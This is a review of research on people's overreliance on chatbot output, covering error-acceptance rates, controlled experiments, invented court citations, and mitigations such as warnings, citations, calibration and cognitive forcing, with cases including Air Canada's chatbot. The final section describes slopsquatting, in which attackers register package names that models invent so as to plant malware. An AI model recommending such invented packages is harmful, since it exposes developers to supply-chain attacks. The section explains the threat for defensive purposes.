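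Expertise affects both how reliable people think an output is and how much effort they need to check it. An analyst who followed the competitor closely would find 14.2% surprising and would know which page of the annual report to open. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer more as output gets harder to verify.

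### Overreliance and underreliance rates

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject.

Suppose the analyst asks the chatbot for 100 growth figures. Ten are wrong, and the analyst accepts eight of those, so the overreliance rate is 80%, although only 8% of all the answers do harm. If the analyst also rejects nine of the 90 correct figures, the underreliance rate is 10%. A firm needs both rates because an analyst who rejected every figure would have an overreliance rate of zero but get no benefit from the chatbot.

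A better model can reduce harm while raising the overreliance rate. Suppose the two errors the analyst caught were absurd and the other eight were plausible. A new model makes only three of the plausible errors and neither absurd one, and the analyst, behaving as before, accepts all three. The overreliance rate rises from 80% to 100%, while the number of harmful answers falls from eight to three. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as models improve, because the output looks more convincing. To choose between two chatbots, the firm should compare harmful answers per hundred. The overreliance rate is more useful for deciding whether analysts need help spotting the remaining errors.

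Both rates treat acceptance as reliance, which isn't always right. An analyst who had already worked out 14.2% from a faulty spreadsheet would accept the chatbot's figure without having relied on it. To separate the two, researchers often ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people then change their answer to the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If the analyst first guessed 10.2%, saw 14.2% and settled on 13.2%, the weight of advice would be 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

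These measures suit a single question with a single answer. In a long conversation, a user may accept a chatbot's argument but not its conclusion, or keep one sentence of a paragraph and rewrite the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's draft with the finished text, tracking how much the user adopts from one turn to the next, and recording whether the user opens any sources.

### What controlled experiments have found

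Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know which outputs are wrong, so for *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted the errors themselves. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

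In the experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for those working alone.

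Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can recognise errors when that is their only task. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result has the properties it should have. They showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, in a balanced mix of correct and incorrect. One function, for example, returned the items two lists had in common. An incorrect assertion for it looked sensible but would reject a correct result if an item appeared twice in the first list. The programmers were about equally confident about correct and incorrect assertions, at roughly 4 out of 5.

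Some assertions came with an explanatory comment, but comments brought no overall improvement. Comments that described the assertion wrongly or imprecisely lowered accuracy compared with exact ones. They also raised confidence, from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with errors that a model made by itself. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

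The table gives the share of wrong output that participants accepted and the share of correct output they rejected. For CORA, it includes only cases where the advice could have made a difference.

| Experiment | Wrong output accepted | Correct output rejected | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 79.8% | 7.3% | Puzzles on which the participant consulted the chatbot |
| Kaufman and Murali | 51% | 26% | All assertions shown |
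| Chanda and colleagues | 35.4% | 35.7% | For wrong output, the physician's first answer was right; for correct output, it was wrong |

The physicians accepted wrong answers far less often than the puzzle solvers did, but much of the difference could come from which cases the studies counted. Physicians who started with the right answer could compare it with CORA's wrong one. The puzzle figure also includes people who would have picked the tempting answer even without the chatbot. If Shaw and Nave had divided by all the puzzles with a wrong chatbot answer, including those on which nobody consulted it, their figure would have been about 42%.

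In one respect, the programmers' 51% is the most worrying of the three. The researchers had asked them to check the output, so they weren't skipping a check to save time. Telling people to review output more carefully would do little about errors they can't recognise.

A rate is also a poor measure of the amount of harm. In the CORA experiment, 23 of 736 decisions went from right to wrong after the physician saw the advice, and 110 went from wrong to right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which adopting wrong AI advice caused harm in 12 observations, or 0.2%. That figure is a share of all observations, so pathologists could have accepted most of the wrong advice they received, if they received very little.

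In the CORA experiment, when CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA. If at least one source did, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. Trusting answers that seemed supported was a good rule overall, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. The rule failed in the few cases where a source seemed to back a wrong answer.

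This finding is tentative because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to judge its sources supportive. The groups were also small, with 23 and 25 cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports another trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% for the half who received unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

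After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that even trained physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice. It had no group without AI and no group without training, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none or whether the training helped.

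### When skipping a check is reasonable

Accepting an answer without checking it isn't always a mistake. A check is worth making if

chance that the check catches an error × chance that the answer is wrong × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, 2% of answers are wrong, an uncaught error costs $500 and a check takes $5 worth of the analyst's time. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $8, which is more than it costs. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the expected saving is $4, which is less than the check costs. The check breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%.

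A more accurate model is certain to reduce harm only if people keep checking its answers as they did before. At an error rate of 2%, the analyst checks every answer and misses a fifth of the errors, so 0.4% of answers do harm. At 1%, the analyst stops checking and misses all the errors, so 1% of answers do harm. The better model has raised the overreliance rate from 20% to 100% and more than doubled the harm. Stopping is still sensible for the analyst, because the total cost per answer falls from $7 ($2 for errors and $5 for checks) to $5 for errors alone.

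The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If a client would bear the $500 loss but checking takes $5 worth of the analyst's time, the analyst has a reason to skip checks that the client would gladly pay for.

People rarely know the numbers they would need to apply the rule, and their chance of catching an error can be much lower than they think. If the analyst recognised errors only as well as Kaufman and Murali's programmers, who caught 49%, the check in the first example would save $4.90, less than the $5 it costs. The programmers also rejected 26% of the correct assertions, and the rule does not account for such mistakes. Many remedies for users aim to identify which answers deserve a check and to make checking easier.

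Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system can be rational if it is statistically better than the person. Their participants had no obvious way of knowing that the chatbot would be wrong on about half of the puzzles, and their experience of chatbots elsewhere would probably have suggested a much lower error rate, so following it was arguably reasonable. The counterargument is that checking took little effort. Anyone who added a ten-cent ball to a bat costing a dollar more would get $1.20 and see that the answer was wrong.

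### Signs of overreliance in how people work

Researchers can plant errors in AI output and count how many go uncorrected, but a firm can't do this in everyday work because it doesn't know which answers are wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance that software could detect without knowing the right answer, such as how people scroll, type and paste.

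In one study, 77 people from two universities worked on three kinds of task, each with a 15-minute limit. Participants ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, altered 11 facts from the article and supplied 20 false travel details. It defended these errors if a participant challenged it. For the article and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that appeared in the participant's final text. For the ranking, the score reflected how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it.

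A browser extension recorded participants' actions. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a machine-learning model to group similar sequences of actions. They kept the 54 of 154 groups whose average overreliance score also held for recordings set aside for testing. Of these, 18 had clearly high or low scores.

Liu and colleagues identified five patterns in these groups:

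- **Pasting.** When planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs without changes. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- **Reading first.** People with low scores read the article or the trip instructions closely at the start, and several reported having a rough idea of their own before they used the chatbot.
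- **Going back for each step.** In the ranking task, people with high scores returned to the chatbot's answer for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. People with low scores read the answer and then ranked the items by themselves.
- **Coarse editing.** When summarising the article, people with high scores scrolled quickly to the top or bottom of the page and moved long blocks of text. People with low scores changed particular words and phrases.
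- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Nine participants in the ranking task paused and questioned the chatbot before accepting its answer. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant explained his or her disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me".

The last pattern is the most informative about causes. These participants had noticed that something might be wrong, so the chatbot's confident tone had not fully convinced them. Their mistake was to ask the same chatbot about the possible error instead of checking another source.

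The score partly measures pasting itself, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes the errors in it. This makes the pasting result less surprising. The score also counts planted errors that a participant may never have seen, so a very short itinerary could be scored as careful. The time limit may also have made careful people hurry. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Until such a model exists, a firm could use frequent pasting as a reason to recheck a piece of work, but it would be unfair to judge an employee by it.

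### Reported incidents and invented court citations

Outside experiments, most evidence comes from reported failures. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Three language models classified each incident from its title and description, and the researchers counted it as overreliance only if all three labelled it so. This gave 147 incidents, or 11%. The number per year rose as AI use spread, but overreliance's share of all incidents stayed fairly steady.

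One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 78 incidents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.53. The researcher rejected about three in ten of the models' overreliance labels, and the models missed a similar share of the incidents that the researcher labelled as overreliance. The published figures for this test are not fully consistent, because the sample should have contained 50 incidents that the models labelled as overreliance and the results show 37. Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe trends, which is about as much as the labels can support. The overreliance label also covers reliance on any kind of AI without adequate verification, so the 147 incidents do not all involve language models.

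Invented court citations are much easier to identify, because a case either exists or doesn't. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for standing by the fake cases as well as for the original error. The first filing is a clear example of overreliance, but the judge found that the lawyers later acted in bad faith.

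Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, runs the database from which this summary comes. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). This fits the evidence that people without expertise find errors harder to spot.

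A lawyer's failure to look up a citation is hard to defend. If the check takes $5 worth of time, catches practically every invented case and avoids a $5,000 loss, it is worth doing whenever more than one citation in a thousand is invented. Someone without a lawyer may need an afternoon for the same check, partly because they first have to find out where to look.

The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, people are receiving fewer invented citations but may be accepting the same share of them as before. The database can't be used to check this, because it generally includes a case only if someone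 accepted an invented citation and filed it, and a court found or implied that it was invented. Lawyers who caught the error before filing don't appear, so nobody can calculate an overreliance rate from these figures.

The decline is also in invented cases, which are the easiest legal errors to check. Hicks points out that AI also makes arguments that quietly hurt the client. These arguments can rest entirely on real cases, so looking up the citations won't reveal the problem. If models stop inventing cases but still make weak arguments from real ones, the count will fall, but the remaining errors will be harder to find.

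A count based on complaints can miss many errors, as an audit of scientific papers shows. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) directly checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors. A similar audit of court filings would probably find many invented citations that no judge has mentioned.

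## Measures that help users decide when to rely on a model

Accuracy notices, warnings, explanations and training courses are meant to change how users assess an answer before accepting it. OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation recommends telling users about a model's risks and limitations, labelling AI-generated content, designing interfaces that encourage responsible use, and giving users "comprehensive training". The AI Exchange also recommends explaining individual answers. The 2025 entry reports no experiments on its recommendations and mentions no drawbacks. Researchers have tested several of these measures, with much less encouraging results than the advice suggests.

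The table shows how each measure might have affected the insurance analyst.

| Measure | What the analyst would see | Step it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A description of the chatbot and its expected accuracy | Judging how reliable its answers are in general |
| Label or warning | A reminder under each answer to verify it | Deciding whether to check |
| Explanation | Reasons for the 14.2% figure | Judging this particular answer |
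| Sources | A link to the annual report, or the page itself | The effort of checking |
| Stated uncertainty | "70% confident", or doubtful words in red | Choosing which answers to check |
| Cognitive forcing | A box for the analyst's own estimate before the chatbot's figure appears | Forming a view before reading the answer |
| Training | A course on how chatbots fail | Any of these, if the analyst remembers the course at the time |

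### Accuracy notices and warnings

OWASP's AI Exchange, in its guidance on transparency, lists what users could be told about a model, including roughly how it works, where its training data came from and how accurate its output is expected to be. The simplest form of transparency is telling users that they are dealing with an AI model, which the EU AI Act requires for chatbots.

An accuracy figure is more useful, because the value of a check depends on how many answers are wrong. But a single figure can hide large differences between tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented folder of finance and insurance documents. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the models correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that needed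 five. A notice with one average would make the analyst too cautious about simple look-ups and too trusting of complicated ones, so the firm would do better to give a figure for each kind of task.

A warning requires no data on the model's accuracy. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a warning that reminded them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning.

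These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following correct advice and following wrong advice. It is a fixed sentence that does not indicate which answers are wrong, so any benefit must come from people reading more carefully. The result is fragile because it was the only significant one among twelve such comparisons (p = 0.04), and chance alone could easily produce one. The reminder did not significantly improve the balance on the jar questions. Participants also saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge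 that users may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

According to the AI Exchange, explainability "can aid in gaining user trust" and can "in some cases" prevent overreliance, for example when a user notices an error in the model's reasoning. But more trust is a benefit only if the model's answer is reliable.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a made-up model that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 82.8% of those that had one. Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had chosen questions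 that most people get wrong.

Explanations can have this effect because a model can write a fluent case for either side. Kim and colleagues produced their explanations by asking ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 study of the roles people give language models in decisions, also found that models gave explanations of similar quality for opposing decisions, often in the same or similar words.

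*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation seems coherent to the reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can give users unjustified confidence and hide the cause of an error. If the chatbot had added that the competitor's growth came from strong sales of motor insurance, the analyst might have treated this as further evidence for the 14.2% figure, even if the model had made up the reason to fit the number.

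An explanation that contains a visible error can lower readers' trust in a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The responses were also under 180 words long and needed no special knowledge, and a contradiction would be much easier to miss in a ten-page report.

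### Sources and evidence

Links to sources worked better than explanations in the same experiment. Without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. But when a wrong answer came with both sources and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation removed most of the reduction that sources had achieved.

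Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a firm can't assume about the sources its own chatbot cites. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. The physicians who used CORA usually gave up a correct answer when a cited source seemed to back the wrong one.

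One remedy is to put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open without leaving the page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

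The researchers also varied the explanation. Some participants read why the model reached its verdict, and others read which parts of the evidence made it more or less certain. A control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. The type of explanation did not significantly change how often people relied on the model. Participants used 39.5% of wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. Overall, they used 35.7% of wrong verdicts and 73.4% of correct ones.

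Participants read far more evidence than those in Kim and colleagues' study. Both documents were opened for every claim by 64% of participants, and only three people opened none. Explanations partly replaced this reading. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

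Warren and colleagues conclude that accessible evidence helps people evaluate AI output. That is plausible, but every participant had the evidence, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the evidence reduced overreliance. It would also be unfair to compare the 35.7% with the much higher rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Participants who doubted a verdict could choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas an analyst with an hour left would need time to do it.

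### Calibration, and how well models meet it

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Researchers compare confidence and accuracy over many answers because a single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated.

The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap can be zero even when a model is badly calibrated, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error avoids this by grouping answers into bands of similar confidence and averaging the absolute gaps across bands, weighted by the number of answers in each.

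The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between the confidence stated for each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 (0.9²) at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. Someone who guessed at random among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models in the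 test.

Sánchez's results for later models show how much calibration depends on the task. On a quiz about reading charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. On the questions about finance and insurance documents, it stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on those questions when the folder contained only relevant documents, but it was underconfident on the charts, with 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy. These figures are rough because there were only 41 questions about documents, but they are a good reason for a firm to test calibration on its own questions.

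Small errors in calibration matter most when a model's stated confidence is near 100%. In the earlier example, where a check costs $5, catches 80% of errors and could prevent a $500 loss, the analyst should skip the check only if the chance of an error is below 1.25%. An answer with 99% confidence implies a 1% chance of error, so the analyst would skip the check. If such answers were right only 82% of the time, skipping the check would cost an average of $90 per answer, compared with $23 if the analyst checked.

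Even perfect calibration may not help a user find errors. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence gives the user no reason to check one answer before another. To be useful, its confidence also needs to be lower on wrong answers than on correct ones.

### How users respond to stated uncertainty

People pay attention to a model's stated confidence even when it is uninformative. Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the model was wrong as often at high certainty as at low certainty. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. A poorly calibrated percentage could therefore lead people to check correct answers and miss incorrect ones.

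Well-calibrated confidence scores also have limits. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Among answers with similar scores, users still couldn't tell which were wrong.

More detailed displays can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on individual words or word fragments, on relations between parts of an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the display itself felt like a check. Marking relations or the whole answer also made people less confident in their own final answers.

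In Bo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, highlighting words led people to follow less advice overall. The method marked words to which the model had given a low probability. Low probability is a poor guide to factual error, because a model may split probability between "rose" and "grew" yet give a high probability to a false figure. The participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the words, so they had little chance of allowing for this.

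### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes users think about a question before they can see or accept a model's answer. The method comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or required pause can interrupt a hasty decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to decisions made with AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the photographs. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one of these versions also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The forcing versions made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

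When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary versions and 48% with forcing. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI picked it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

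Across all the photographs, people identified the ingredient to remove about equally well with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, apparently by roughly five percentage points, judging by the published averages.

Later tests with language models have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before their final review, one group identified assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

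People who examined assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and people who considered a changed step accepted them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, they also found that people who examined assumptions were less likely than the control group to judge a plan correctly.

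*Who Does What?* also reports that forcing may worsen automation bias, citing a study by Ashktorab and colleagues that tested forcing as a defence against hallucinations. Much overreliance remains even when people commit to an answer first. All of Bo and colleagues' participants did so, and those who saw plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer.

OWASP's advice to design interfaces that "encourage responsible use" does little to help developers choose among these designs. A reminder, highlighted words and a withheld answer would all fit the advice, but they had different effects in the same experiment. A developer who follows the advice still needs to test the design with its intended users.

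### User training

OWASP recommends training users on the limitations of language models, the need to verify answers independently, and critical thinking. It also suggests field-specific training so that users can evaluate output about their own work.

Little evidence supports relying on general training. Even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, although the trial couldn't show whether their training had helped.

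Training in a particular field seems more promising because it can teach people to recognise errors. Kaufman and Murali's programmers often missed errors even when spotting them was their only task. A course for the analyst could cover common mistakes in growth figures, such as confusing premium income with total revenue, and show where an annual report gives the correct number. The analyst would then be more likely to catch an error and could check each figure faster.

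### Slower work, annoyance and rejected correct answers

Measures that make people think usually slow them down. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked on sources, compared with 1.08 minutes when they had sources and didn't click. In Bo and colleagues' study, leaving out the final answer on the jar questions nearly doubled the time participants spent on the advice relative to their first attempt.

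Users may also dislike the measures that protect them. Bo and colleagues' participants found all three modified versions, including the reminder, less helpful than plain advice. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing versions as more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who trusted a system more and wanted to use it more often also tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A firm that chose its chatbot by user satisfaction could therefore pick a design that makes errors harder to catch.

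A measure that reduces overreliance can cause more errors than it prevents, because it can also increase underreliance. Suppose the analyst and the chatbot disagree on 100 figures, and the chatbot is right about 80 of them. If the analyst behaved like Bo and colleagues' participants on the logic questions, highlighting uncertain words would stop the analyst following about four wrong answers (18% of 20). It would also make the analyst reject about eleven more correct ones (14% of 80), and each rejection would leave the analyst's own wrong figure in the board paper. If the chatbot were right about only 20 of the 100, highlighting would prevent up to 14 errors and cause about three. The increase in rejected correct advice was not statistically significant, so these numbers are only illustrative. Even so, a firm needs to know how often its chatbot is right in disagreements with analysts before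 it makes them more sceptical of the chatbot.

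## When software acts on output that nobody has checked

The insurance analyst at least had a chance to doubt the 14.2%, by remembering a different figure or checking the annual report. Suppose the firm instead connects the chatbot to a pricing program that reads competitors' growth figures every month and adjusts the firm's premiums. The program does neither, so it will use any number that arrives in the expected format.

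Developers also pass model output to software in other forms, such as code that a computer runs, a database query, a support ticket, a reply sent straight to a customer, or notes that another model reads. Warnings and explanations can't help when nobody reads them. Invicti links misinformation's 2026 rise in OWASP's list to output passed to software this way. OWASP's AI Exchange advises developers to treat output as untrusted if they don't trust the model or its training data. That condition is too narrow to cover accidental errors, because Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can generate errors even when its training data contain none.

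### The Air Canada chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets in both directions and applied for a refund on 17 November. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

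Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

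Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

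Moffatt believed a wrong answer, but the tribunal found this reasonable and held that the company had the duty to check it. A company that uses software to answer customers can't assume a similar tribunal would blame them for believing what it tells them.

The case is weaker evidence about language models because, as the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution*, the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the reply could have been text that an employee wrote and nobody updated. OWASP's 2025 entry nevertheless lists the case as an example of a model's factual inaccuracy.

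### Invented package names

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A one-line command containing a package's name downloads the code, and installing the package can also run that code. Anyone can register most unused names, including made-up names that appear in AI output, so an attacker can publish harmful code under them. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

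*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of software package names invented by models. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% came back all ten times and 39% never did. The recurring names are the useful ones to an attacker, who can find them by asking models the same questions developers ask.

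Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was 4.8%, so the old gap between open and commercial models had closed in this small sample. An earlier version gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but Churilov found that some of the packages counted as invented were real.

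The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, while Churilov took names only from the models' answers. Churilov's models had no access to a package registry, which a coding agent may have.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model. Within about six months, only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had been registered. At least one registration contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep them from attackers.

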